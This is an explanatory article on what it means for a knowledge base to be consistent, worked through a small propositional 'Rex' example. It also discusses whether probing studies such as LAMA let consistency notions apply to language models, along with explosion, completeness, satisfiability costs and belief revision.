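# Consistency of Knowledge Bases as the Absence of Contradictions, and Its Application to Language Models

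## What are a knowledge base and a language model?

A knowledge base is a set of sentences in a formal language, together with a procedure that answers queries from them. It is consistent when no contradiction follows from its sentences. Knowledge bases come from symbolic artificial intelligence, the older tradition of building systems out of explicit statements and formal reasoning. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases (Second Edition)* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) treats them as central to that tradition, in which designers give a system the necessary knowledge and let it infer the rest, rather than programming it for particular tasks. A language model is a neural network, trained on text, that gives probabilities for the next piece of text. It contains no list of sentences to check for contradictions, but people ask it factual questions much as they would query a knowledge base, so researchers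 have tried to apply the notion of consistency to language models too.

### Sentences, rules and interpretations

In the simplest formal language, a sentence is anything that is either true or false. artint.info's *5.1 Propositions*, part of an online textbook of artificial intelligence, starts from atoms, which are sentences with no internal structure, and builds longer sentences out of them with connectives such as "not", "and", "or" and "if-then". A small example needs three atoms:

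- d: Rex is a dog
- m: Rex is a mammal
- f: Rex is a fish

Negation, written ¬, reverses a truth value, so ¬f ("Rex is not a fish") is true exactly when f is false. An "if-then" rule, written with an arrow, is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. The rule d→m ("if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal") is therefore true whenever Rex is not a dog. The arrow does not mean that the condition causes or explains the conclusion.

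The Rex knowledge base stores three sentences: d, d→m, and m→¬f ("if Rex is a mammal, Rex is not a fish").

An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, and so describes one way the world could be. Three atoms allow eight interpretations.

| d | m | f | d→m | m→¬f | All three stored sentences true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | no |
| true | true | false | true | true | yes |
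| true | false | true | false | true | no |
| true | false | false | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | true | false | no |
| false | true | false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | true | true | no |
| false | false | false | true | true | no |

A set of sentences entails a sentence when every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes that sentence true. (Logicians call an interpretation that makes the whole set true a "model" of the set, a usage unrelated to language models.) Only one interpretation makes the whole Rex base true, and in it m is true and f is false. The Rex base therefore entails m and ¬f, although it stores neither.

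*Exception-Based Knowledge Updates* (Slota and Leite, 2017) calls a knowledge base complete when exactly one interpretation satisfies it. The Rex base is complete by that definition, but only because its vocabulary is so small. If we add a fourth atom, b for "Rex is brown", two interpretations satisfy the stored sentences, one with b true and one with b false, so the base entails neither b nor ¬b. Most sizable knowledge bases leave a great many sentences undecided in this way.

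The letters have meaning only to the designer. According to artint.info, a computer has access only to the stored sentences, not to the world the designer had in mind. If those sentences are true of that world, whatever they entail is also true of it. If the designer stores a false sentence, what the stored sentences entail may be false too. For example, if Rex is in fact a goldfish, the three stored sentences still don't contradict each other, but the derived sentence ¬f is false.

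### Stored facts and derived facts

Checking every interpretation is practical with three atoms. Thirty atoms have more than a billion interpretations, so practical systems derive consequences by manipulating the sentences instead. The central rule of derivation is modus ponens, which derives a conclusion from a rule and its condition, and it applies twice in the Rex base.

1. From d and d→m, derive m.
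2. From m and m→¬f, derive ¬f.

artint.info's *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* sets out two procedures built on this step. One works forward. It begins with an empty set of conclusions, looks for any rule whose conditions are all in the set already, adds that rule's conclusion, and repeats until nothing new appears. (A stored fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so the facts go in without further ado.) No rule fires more than once, and with suitable indexing the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the knowledge base. The other procedure works backward from a query. Asked for m, it finds a rule that ends in m, replaces the goal m with that rule's condition d, finds d among the stored facts, and stops with the answer yes.

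Such a procedure is sound if it derives only sentences that the knowledge base entails, and complete if it derives all of them. (Slota and Leite use completeness for a property of a set of sentences instead.) Both of the textbook's procedures are sound and complete for definite clauses, a restricted language in which every stored sentence is either an atom or a rule leading from atoms to a single atom.

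The Rex base falls just outside that language because the conclusion of m→¬f is a negation, and definite clauses never entail the negation of an atom. Modus ponens still handles this example, but it does not handle every base containing negations. For example, d→m and ¬m entail that Rex is not a dog, since the rule would be false if d were true and m false. Modus ponens cannot derive ¬d, because it can apply the rule only when d is available. What follows from a knowledge base can therefore differ from what a given procedure derives from it, and the difference matters when the question is what a system ought to answer.

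Unlike stored facts, derived facts also depend on the sentences they are derived from. Deleting d from the Rex base also removes m and ¬f. And because consequences don't need to be stored, sentences that look compatible can conflict. Suppose an editor adds f to the Rex base. ¬f is not among the four stored sentences, but it can be derived from them in two steps, so the base now yields both f and ¬f.

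### What a missing fact means

Neither b ("Rex is brown") nor ¬b can be derived from the original Rex base. In the textbook's definite-clause system, the answer to the query b is "no", which according to artint.info means only that the stored sentences do not settle whether Rex is brown. Reading "no" as "Rex is not brown" requires an additional assumption.

Reiter (1977) gave that assumption its standard formulation in *On Closed World Data Bases*, which distinguishes two ways of treating a fact that cannot be proved from a database. Under the open-world assumption, only what can be proved counts as an answer, and a missing fact is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, we can infer the negation of any atom that we cannot prove. Reiter summarizes this as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". His example is an airline database. If it has no entry showing that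 Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a user rightly concludes that the flight does not, because airlines list all their flights.

The main advantage of the closed-world assumption is that negative facts don't have to be stored. Reiter describes a database with four teachers, three students, and four stored facts about who teaches whom. Twelve pairings are possible, so recording the negative facts would mean storing eight more. Without them, the open-world answer to "who does not teach student B?" is nobody, because the stored facts don't prove that any particular teacher does not teach B. The closed-world answer is the two teachers whom no entry links to B, which matches common sense. In larger domains, the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, and storing them is not feasible.

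Closing the world relies on the strong assumption that the database has no gaps. Where there are gaps, the convention treats the missing facts as false. The conclusions are also provisional. artint.info's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a holiday resort. If the stored facts do not place it on a beach, the system concludes that it is away from the beach, and must drop that conclusion when somebody adds the missing fact. In ordinary derivation, adding sentences never removes a consequence.

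The closed-world assumption can make a consistent base inconsistent. Suppose a base stores only "Rex is in the kitchen or Rex is in the garden". Neither half can be proved from the base, so the assumption adds the negation of each, and the two negations together contradict the stored sentence. Reiter, who gives the same case in symbols, proved that this cannot happen to a consistent base made up of Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a sentence that, when written as alternatives joined by "or", has at most one alternative without a negation sign. All three sentences in the earlier Rex base are Horn clauses (m→¬f, for instance, is equivalent to "¬m or ¬f"), so that base is consistent with or without the closed-world assumption.

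The two readings nonetheless reach ¬f for different reasons. Under the open reading, the base yields "Rex is not a fish" only because it contains the rule m→¬f. Under the closed reading, it would yield ¬f even without that rule, because nothing proves f. Reiter showed that purely negative rules like this one make no difference to closed-world answers in consistent Horn bases. The closed reading therefore gives the same answer whether the base proves ¬f or merely fails to prove f, and only the open reading distinguishes the two cases.

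Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, credited the paper with the simple but fundamental observation that the two ways of interpreting a database's content are equally reasonable. The stored sentences do not determine which one to use. Under the open reading, a user can ask about the state of the knowledge base as well as about the world, so "Is Rex brown?" and "Does the knowledge base determine whether Rex is brown?" are separate questions. Levesque (1981), in *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases*, argued that querying an incomplete knowledge base requires a language that can express both questions.

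### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The network converts the preceding tokens into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a large table of learned numbers to get one score for each vocabulary item, and rescales the scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

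Training adjusts the learned numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network predicts its training text well. If that text mentions dogs and mammals often enough, the network will tend to predict "mammal" after "A dog is a". But the sentence d→m isn't stored at any one location in the file of weights, so no one can delete it as they could delete a line from the Rex base. Whether anything in the network counts as a knowledge base is disputed.

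### The 2019 proposal

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison into a research programme. Building a knowledge base from text was laborious. It took several programs, run in sequence, to recognise names, link them to the right entities and extract relations, and errors accumulated at each step. Petroni and colleagues proposed asking a language model to fill in a blank instead. The model received "Dante was born in ___" in place of the conventional query (Dante, born-in, X). They counted the model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing word.

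Their test, named LAMA, drew facts from four collections: biographical facts from Wikipedia, relations from the public knowledge base Wikidata, everyday associations from ConceptNet (a collection of common-sense relations), and 305 reading-comprehension questions reworded as blanks. They wrote one template by hand for each biographical and Wikidata relation, allowed only single-word answers, and had six models rank the same vocabulary of about 21,000 words. The best performer was BERT-large, a network of 340 million parameters that Google researchers had trained to restore masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. (The chat systems of today extend a text from left to right instead.)

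On the Wikidata relations, BERT-large ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to express the tested facts and generous help in matching names. On the biographical facts, BERT-large scored 10.5% and the extraction system 7.6%. BERT-large's accuracy depended heavily on the type of relation. It scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as countries and capitals, but only 24.3% on relations where many subjects pair with many objects. On the reworded questions, it scored 17.4%, compared with 37.5% for a purpose-built question-answering system.

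These scores were respectable for a network that had not been trained to answer questions, and Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might eventually become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also acknowledged that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without any real understanding, and that the wording of a template affected the score, so a fact could seem present under one phrasing and absent under another. They argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models held. But a lower bound does not settle which answer to count when two phrasings of one question produce different answers. And since LAMA marked each blank separately against a reference answer, a model could score highly while giving answers that contradicted one another.

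One of their examples concerns the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. For the blank after "was born in", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same score to one decimal place, a probability of roughly 17% each, with Naples close behind. A conventional knowledge base either yields "Conti was born in Florence" or does not, but BERT ranked some 21,000 words by probability, so someone has to decide how high a probability counts as an assertion and how low a probability counts as a denial.

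## When is a knowledge base consistent?

BERT's probabilities leave it open which sentences the network asserts. A knowledge base made of formal sentences has no such gap, so logicians can define consistency for it exactly. Three definitions are in common use. A base is consistent if:

- there is no sentence that the base derives together with its negation;
- there is at least one sentence that the base does not derive;
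- there is at least one interpretation that makes every sentence in the base true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) uses "consistent" only for bases from which one cannot derive both a sentence and its negation, and calls a base "satisfiable" if some interpretation makes all of it true. Writers on knowledge bases often define consistency by interpretations instead. Slota and Leite call a base consistent if at least one interpretation satisfies it, and Corea, Kampik and Potyka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement*, call a set of sentences inconsistent if none does. In classical logic all three definitions apply to the same bases, but proving this requires the right rules of derivation.

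### Contradictions that nobody wrote down

The original Rex base (d, d→m and m→¬f) is satisfiable, since one of its eight interpretations makes all three sentences true. An editor then adds f ("Rex is a fish"). The next table lists which of the four stored sentences are false in each interpretation.

| d | m | f | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | m→¬f |
| true | true | false | f |
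| true | false | true | d→m |
| true | false | false | d→m, f |
| false | true | true | d, m→¬f |
| false | true | false | d, f |
| false | false | true | d |
| false | false | false | d, f |

Every row contains at least one false sentence, so the enlarged base is inconsistent. But none of the four sentences is the negation of another. An editor who searched the list for some p standing next to ¬p would find nothing, because ¬f turns up only after two steps of derivation. Containing no such pair is therefore a weaker property than consistency. Every consistent base has it, and so do many inconsistent ones. (For a deductively closed set, which already contains everything it entails, the search would be enough.)

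In four of the rows only one sentence is false, a different one each time. Deleting any one of these four sentences would make the base consistent again, so the editor cannot tell from the table which one is the mistake.

Merging knowledge bases can easily produce clashes of this kind. Corea and colleagues give the example of two agents with information about credit applications. One stores the sentence that a customer cannot be both creditworthy and on the ban list. The other stores the sentences that the customer has platinum status, that platinum customers are creditworthy, and that the customer is on the ban list. Each base is consistent by itself, but their union is inconsistent, even though it too contains no sentence alongside its negation.

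Two bases are jointly consistent exactly when some interpretation satisfies both. Corea and colleagues use this fact to let agents check whether their bases are jointly consistent without revealing their contents. The agents list all interpretations in the same order, and each puts a 1 in the rows that satisfy its own base. An encrypted calculation then shows whether any row has a 1 from both. In the Rex table, an agent holding the original base would mark only the second row, while an agent holding f would mark the first, third, fifth and seventh.

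### Explosion

In classical logic, an inconsistent base derives every sentence that its language can express. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. The enlarged Rex base contains no information about colour, but it still yields b ("Rex is brown"):

1. Derive f, which is one of the stored sentences.
2. Derive ¬f from d, d→m and m→¬f.
3. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that ¬b. The derivations of f and ¬f still go through under this supposition.
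4. Classical logic rejects any supposition under which a contradiction follows, so ¬¬b.
5. Two negations cancel out, so b.

If we suppose b in step 3 instead, the same argument ends in ¬b. The base therefore returns yes for both "Is Rex brown?" and "Is Rex not brown?", so a user learns nothing from either answer.

A base entails b unless some interpretation makes the whole base true and b false. No interpretation makes the enlarged Rex base true, so the base entails b and every other statement.

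Many people find step 4 suspicious because the contradiction had nothing to do with Rex's colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with premises about human nature that lead to both "A hot dog is a sandwich" and its negation. We could reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the premises, but it seems odd to conclude something unrelated, such as that the economy is sound. Some logics block the inference for this reason. Classical logic allows it, and without it derivation would not match entailment.

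Whether a working system can derive every sentence from a contradiction depends on its rules. A program that applies only modus ponens would derive m and ¬f from the enlarged Rex base and then stop, without deriving b. The definitions give different results for that program. The base is inconsistent by the definition that rules out deriving both a sentence and its negation, but consistent by the second definition on the list, because there are many sentences the program does not derive.

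### Why the definitions agree

With the full rules of classical logic, a base is free of contradictions exactly when there is some sentence it does not derive. If it derives a sentence and its negation, then by explosion it derives every sentence. If it never derives both a sentence and its negation, then for any sentence and its negation, there is at least one of the two that it does not derive.

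If some interpretation satisfies the base, soundness guarantees that the base derives no contradiction. The converse requires completeness. To prove the first claim, suppose an interpretation makes the whole base true and the base derives both f and ¬f. Sound rules derive only what the base entails, so f and ¬f would both be true in that interpretation, which is impossible because negation reverses truth values.

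This argument would fail if a rule were unsound. For example, a program might derive d from d→m and m, which amounts to concluding that Rex is a dog because he is a mammal. The sentences in the base d→m, m, ¬d are all true if Rex is a cat. But the program would derive d from this base, find ¬d among the stored sentences, and wrongly report a contradiction.

If a base derives no contradiction, some interpretation satisfies it, provided the inference rules are complete. If no interpretation satisfied the base, it would entail every sentence, including f and ¬f, and complete rules would derive both. Modus ponens alone is not complete and misses some contradictions. Suppose a base contains these sentences: Rex is in the kitchen or the garden; if he is in the kitchen, he is at home; if he is in the garden, he is at home; he is not at home. No interpretation makes all four true. But modus ponens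 cannot be applied to either conditional, because the base contains neither "Rex is in the kitchen" nor "Rex is in the garden", so it derives nothing new and does not detect the contradiction.

Open Logic Project's *Soundness and Completeness*, from an open textbook of logic, describes an unsound system as too strong and an incomplete one as too weak. Soundness is usually easy to prove, by checking that no single rule leads from truth to falsehood. Completeness is harder to prove; Kurt Gödel published a proof in 1930 for first-order logic, the richer language that can refer to individuals and use "every" and "some". The textbook calls it "a deep and perhaps surprising result" that if no contradiction can be derived from a description, some structure matches it.

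The usual proof builds the interpretation out of the sentences themselves. It has three stages:

1. List every sentence of the language in some order.
2. Go down the list and add each sentence to the base if the result is still free of contradictions. Otherwise skip it. The final set is consistent, and for every sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation.
3. Define an interpretation by making an atom true if it belongs to the final set and false if it does not. Then check, working up from short sentences to long ones, that this interpretation makes exactly the members of the set true.

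For the original Rex base with b added to the vocabulary, the procedure always ends up with d, m and ¬f. Whether it ends up with b or ¬b depends on the order of the list. If b comes before ¬b and anything else that settles Rex's colour, the procedure adds b and later rejects ¬b, and in the resulting interpretation Rex is a brown dog. First-order logic needs one extra step before stage 1. For each sentence of the form "there is something such that …", the proof introduces a new name for such a thing, so that the interpretation has individuals for the sentences to refer to.

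### One sentence for the whole base

A knowledge base with finitely many sentences permits a fourth definition: the base is consistent if its negation is not a tautology. A tautology is a sentence that is true in every interpretation. To negate a whole base, join its sentences with "and" and put ¬ in front of the result. For the original Rex base this gives

¬(d and (d→m) and (m→¬f)).

This long sentence is false in the one interpretation that satisfies the base, so it is not a tautology. Adding f to the list inside the brackets makes it true in all eight rows, and therefore a tautology. In general, an interpretation makes the negation false exactly when it makes every sentence in the base true, so the negation is a tautology exactly when the base is unsatisfiable.

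The reformulation does not work for an infinite set, because a sentence has finite length and so can't join infinitely many sentences with "and". It can instead be applied to the set's finite subsets. Every derivation uses only finitely many premises, so an inconsistent infinite set always has an inconsistent finite subset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the compactness theorem from this, which states that a set is satisfiable if and only if each of its finite subsets is.

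### Consistency, truth and completeness

A consistent base may be false, as the original Rex base is if Rex is a goldfish. A false base can also have true consequences. For example, a base that stores "Conti was born in Rome" and "if Conti was born in Rome, he was born in Italy" is consistent but false, because the composer was born in Florence. It still entails the true statement that he was born in Italy.

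If every sentence in a knowledge base is true, the base is consistent, because the actual state of the world is an interpretation that satisfies all of them. An inconsistent base therefore contains at least one false sentence. But a consistent base can also contain false sentences, since consistency means only that the sentences could all be true together. For example, a base containing only b and a base containing only ¬b are each consistent, but they contradict each other, so at most one of them can be right about Rex.

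Consistency also differs from completeness of the base, in the sense that Slota and Leite give the word. Counting interpretations gives three cases for the Rex examples:

| Base | Satisfying interpretations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original Rex base plus f | 0 | inconsistent |
| Original Rex base | 1 | consistent and complete |
| Original Rex base with b in the vocabulary | 2 | consistent but incomplete |

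The more interpretations satisfy a knowledge base, the less the base determines about the world. Every interpretation satisfies an empty base, so deleting everything from a base makes it consistent, but it can then no longer be used to answer factual questions.

Some writers instead call a base complete if, for every sentence, it entails that sentence or its negation. An inconsistent base is complete in this sense because it entails both. Stage 2 of the completeness proof shows that every consistent base can be extended to a complete one that is still consistent, though the added sentences may be false. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent base contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its sentences, then it leaves some sentence undecided. So no program can list the sentences of a complete, consistent base that contains that much arithmetic.

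### Classes that can have no members

An ontology is a knowledge base that defines classes and the relations between them, such as "every dog is a mammal". Many ontologies also contain facts about individuals. An ontology with the three rules "every penguin is a bird", "every bird flies" and "no penguin flies" is consistent, because an interpretation with no penguins makes all three true. A rule about penguins is false only if some penguin breaks it, just as d→m is false only if Rex is a dog and not a mammal. But the class of penguins is empty in every interpretation that satisfies this ontology, and ontology designers call such a class unsatisfiable.

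Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin makes the ontology inconsistent. Since birds fly and penguins don't, Tweety would have to both fly and not fly. We can use the same method to test whether any class can have members. We add a statement that an individual whose name appears nowhere in the ontology belongs to the class. If the result is inconsistent, the class can have no members.

An unsatisfiable class has more limited effects than an inconsistent ontology. The three penguin rules entail that all penguins fly, that all penguins are purple, and anything else of the form "all penguins are …", because there are no penguins to serve as counterexamples. They entail that all dogs are purple only once Tweety is added, which makes the ontology inconsistent.

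An unsatisfiable class is still nearly always a sign of error, because people who write rules about penguins generally believe that penguins exist. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information*, build this belief into a stricter definition. They consider strict rules, such as "all birds fly", and defeasible rules, such as "typically, penguins don't fly", and read both as conditional probabilities. They call a set of rules consistent if there are probability assignments that give every strict rule a probability of 1 and every defeasible rule a probability as close to 1 as we like, without giving any rule's condition a probability of zero. The last requirement excludes the interpretation with no penguins.

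One of Goldszmidt and Pearl's examples combines "all birds fly", "typically, penguins are birds" and "typically, penguins don't fly". Their test looks for a truth assignment that makes the condition and conclusion of a defeasible rule true without violating any other rule. For the rule "typically, penguins are birds", suppose that Tweety is a penguin and a bird. If Tweety flies, this violates the rule that penguins don't fly, and if Tweety doesn't fly, it violates the rule that all birds fly. The other defeasible rule fails the test in the same way, so the set is inconsistent. Weakening the first rule to "typically, birds fly" makes the set consistent, with penguins as the exceptional birds. The test can thus distinguish an exception from a contradiction, whereas the ordinary definition accepts both sets of rules as long as the knowledge base doesn't state that a particular individual is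 a penguin.

### The cost of checking

A truth table can determine the consistency of any finite base in propositional logic, the language of atoms and connectives used for Rex, but each new atom doubles the number of rows. Deciding whether a satisfying interpretation exists, known as the satisfiability problem, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly verify a proposed interpretation, and that every other problem with quickly verifiable solutions can be translated into this one. No known algorithm solves all cases in a time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the base, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists assume but nobody has proved.

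How far the cost must exceed that became less certain in October 2026. A conjecture from 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned bases of clauses, each consisting of at most three alternatives joined by "or". It held that the worst-case time for n atoms grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms run in time

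2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for clauses of any fixed maximum length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which remains plausible. It rules out any algorithm whose exponent is a lower power of the length of the input, such as its 0.99th power.

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) will not noticeably speed up consistency checks for people who maintain knowledge bases. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works out the constants hidden in the proof for bases with a limited number of clauses per atom. The proof guarantees a shorter running time than a full truth table only if the number of atoms and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. In practice, people use solvers that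 exploit regularities in the input. These solvers handle many large bases well but can still take exponential time on hard ones.

Consistency is much faster to check for Horn clauses, the restricted form to which all the Rex sentences belong. Goldszmidt and Pearl, citing earlier work, give a running time proportional to the total number of times that atoms occur in the clauses. The method first derives every atom that follows from the stored ones. It then checks the purely negative clauses, such as m→¬f, which is equivalent to "not both m and f". If it has derived all the atoms in any one of these clauses, the base is inconsistent. Otherwise, making the derived atoms true and all the others false satisfies the base.

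For the original Rex base, the method derives d and m and sets f to false, which gives the only row of the table that satisfies the base. With f added, it derives d, m and f, but m→¬f means that m and f cannot both be true. Unlike the modus ponens program and the kitchen example, the method cannot miss a contradiction, because any interpretation that satisfies a Horn base must make every derived atom true.

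In first-order logic, an interpretation consists of a collection of individuals together with their properties and relations. The collection may be infinite, so a finite table cannot list every interpretation. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order base, whether it is consistent.

A program can still detect any inconsistent base by generating all derivations from it one after another. If the base is inconsistent, completeness guarantees that a finite derivation of a contradiction exists, so the program will eventually reach it and report the inconsistency. If the base is consistent, the search may go on forever, and the user cannot tell at any point whether a contradiction is still to come.

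Searching for a satisfying interpretation at the same time helps only in some cases. Suppose a base states that every event has a later one, that no event is later than itself, and that if one event is later than a second and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third. The whole numbers in their usual order satisfy these statements, so the base is consistent. But no finite interpretation satisfies them, so a program that tried finite interpretations one after another would search forever. Designers of ontology languages therefore often restrict them to fragments of first-order logic in which a consistency check always finishes.

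## Must a consistent knowledge base assert everything that follows from it?

No, a base's consistency depends on what its sentences entail, whether or not anyone draws those consequences. The original Rex base (d, d→m and m→¬f) entails m, "Rex is a mammal", and is consistent whether or not it lists m. When a user asks a system that answers from this base whether Rex is a mammal, the system can assert m by answering yes, deny m by answering that this is false, or stay silent on m by giving no answer or saying that it does not know.

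Let A be the set of sentences that a system asserts and D the set that it denies. Three properties are then worth separating:

- A is consistent if some interpretation makes every sentence in A true.
- A is closed if it contains every sentence that it entails.
- A is compatible with D if A entails no sentence in D.

Suppose the system asserts the three stored Rex sentences and a user then asks about m.

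| Response to "Rex is a mammal" | A | D | A consistent? | A closed? | A compatible with D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assert | stored sentences and m | empty | yes | no | yes |
| stay silent | stored sentences | empty | yes | no | yes |
| deny | stored sentences | m | yes | no | no |

Only the denial conflicts with the stored sentences. Checking A alone would miss this conflict, because A contains the same three sentences whether the system denies m or stays silent about it.

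Asserting m does not make A closed, because ¬f still follows, and so do "m or b", "m and m", "m and m and m" and so on. Any closed set in a language with connectives is infinite, so no system can write one out in full. At most, a system can answer yes to each consequence when asked about it.

Consistency and closure are independent, since all four combinations occur:

| | Closed | Not closed |
|---|---|---|
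| Consistent | everything that the original Rex base entails | the original Rex base |
| Inconsistent | every sentence of the language | the original Rex base plus f |

The set of all sentences is closed under entailment because it already contains every sentence, and it is inconsistent because it contains both b and ¬b. The Rex base plus f is inconsistent, so by explosion it entails every sentence, but it is not closed because it contains only four. If A is inconsistent, it is also incompatible with any denial, since it entails whatever the system denies.

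### Explicit and implicit belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) calls a belief explicit if the agent actively holds it to be true, and implicit if it follows from the agent's explicit beliefs. An agent that stores the three Rex sentences and has never considered m believes m only implicitly.

The standard formal model of belief, which began with the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, describes only implicit belief. It represents a believer by the possible worlds that are compatible with its beliefs, and counts a sentence as believed if it is true in all of them. Every consequence of those beliefs is also true in all of these worlds, as is every logical truth, so the model's believer believes them all, however hard they are to prove. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

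For explicit beliefs, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. If d is both true and false in a situation and m is neither, then d and d→m are both true there, because d→m means "not d, or m" and ¬d is true. But m is not true there, so an agent can explicitly believe d and d→m without explicitly believing m. For the same reason, an agent can have contradictory explicit beliefs without explicitly believing everything.

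Levesque's agents still draw some conclusions automatically. Any situation that makes d true also makes "d or b" true, so an agent that explicitly believes Rex is a dog also explicitly believes that he is a dog or brown. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* removes this requirement with a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have explicit beliefs about it. An agent that isn't aware of the concept of brown then has no explicit belief about "d or b".

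### Belief bases and belief sets

Researchers on belief revision, who study how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives, draw a similar distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a belief set is closed, whereas a belief base usually is not. The base contains only beliefs that the agent holds independently of others. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* has "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" in their belief set, but it would not be in their base because they believe it only as a consequence of the first belief.

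Belief sets are an idealisation, since no person believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by reading a belief set as the sentences a person is committed to believing, not the ones they actually believe. On that reading, an agent who is silent about a consequence of their beliefs has not yet acted on a commitment, but has not contradicted it.

Two bases can have the same closure and still change differently in response to new information, so the closure alone doesn't determine how a base will change. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob also believes that the party will support the subsidy, and he believes that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Each man's beliefs entail the other's,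 so their closures are identical. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she won't.

The loss is greatest when a base is inconsistent, because all inconsistent bases have the same closure, the belief set containing every sentence of the language. The Rex base plus f has a contradiction about fish, and a base containing only b and ¬b has one about colour. After closure the two are the same set, and nobody can tell from it which sentences caused the contradiction. Finding and repairing a contradiction therefore requires the unclosed list.

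### Assertion and denial as the starting point

The philosopher Greg Restall defines valid argument in terms of assertion and denial. Restall (2019) writes [X : Y] for the position of someone who has asserted every sentence in X and denied every sentence in Y. If the argument from X to Y is valid, that position is out of bounds. The argument from d and d→m to m is valid, so asserting both premises and denying m is out of bounds. But a speaker who has asserted the premises doesn't have to assert m, and can instead stay silent about it or withdraw one of the premises.

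Restall allows several sentences in Y, an idea he defended in *Multiple Conclusions* (2005). This makes his condition stricter than compatibility as defined above. Suppose a system asserts "Rex is in the kitchen or Rex is in the garden" and denies both "Rex is in the kitchen" and "Rex is in the garden". The asserted sentence entails neither denied sentence, so A is compatible with D. But the position is still out of bounds, because no interpretation makes the asserted sentence true and both denied sentences false. A check has to test all the denials together to catch such cases.

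In classical logic, a position is within bounds exactly when some interpretation makes everything asserted true and everything denied false. That interpretation also makes any further sentence either true or false, so the speaker can always do at least one of asserting or denying that sentence and remain within bounds. A system that asserts the Rex base might say nothing about b, "Rex is brown", or about m. It could later assert or deny b and remain within bounds, but it could not deny m without first withdrawing something.

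### Is denying a sentence the same as asserting its negation?

In classical logic, a consistency check gives the same result whether or not a knowledge base must assert everything that follows from it. A set of assertions A entails q exactly when no interpretation satisfies both A and ¬q. Denying q is therefore inconsistent with A in the same cases as asserting ¬q, so a program can test a denial by adding ¬q to A and checking consistency.

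*Multiple Conclusions* nonetheless argues that denying a sentence should not be analysed as asserting its negation. One reason to agree is that some people seem to do one without the other. Suppose Rex is a medium-sized dog. Someone who thinks that borderline cases have no truth value may deny both "Rex is a big dog" and "Rex is not a big dog". If each denial were the assertion of a negation, this person would be asserting a contradiction. Conversely, dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, assert both a sentence and its negation in special cases, such as "this sentence is false", and do not take themselves to have denied either.

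The opposing view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, is that there is only one act, assertion, and that "not" is part of the content asserted. Embedded sentences provide a good argument for this view. In "if Rex is not a mammal, he is not a dog", the speaker doesn't deny that Rex is a mammal, so "not" cannot always signal an act of denial. But this shows only that we need negation as well as denial, not that we can do without denial.

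The identification also affects how consistency relates to closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* derives a ban on inconsistent beliefs from the demand for closure by assuming that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same sentence at once, and that disbelieving a sentence amounts to believing its negation. Suppose someone believes all four sentences of the enlarged Rex base.

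1. The first three sentences entail ¬f.
2. If the person's beliefs are closed, they believe ¬f.
3. By the second assumption, they disbelieve f.
4. But f is the fourth sentence, so they also believe f, which the first assumption rules out.

This does not make the two properties dependent, since the set of all sentences is still closed and inconsistent. The argument shows that, given the two assumptions, no one could believe every sentence in that set. Without the second assumption, the argument stops at step 2, with a person who believes both f and ¬f.

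According to the encyclopedia, disbelieving a sentence differs from not believing it. Whatever one's view of negation, a person can lack a belief in a sentence without denying it, because they are waiting for more evidence or have never thought about it.

### How the closed-world assumption turns silence into denial

A knowledge base that uses the closed-world assumption treats every statement it cannot derive as false, so it cannot leave any statement undecided. Even if its stored facts are complete, it will wrongly treat as false anything that follows from them but that it cannot derive.

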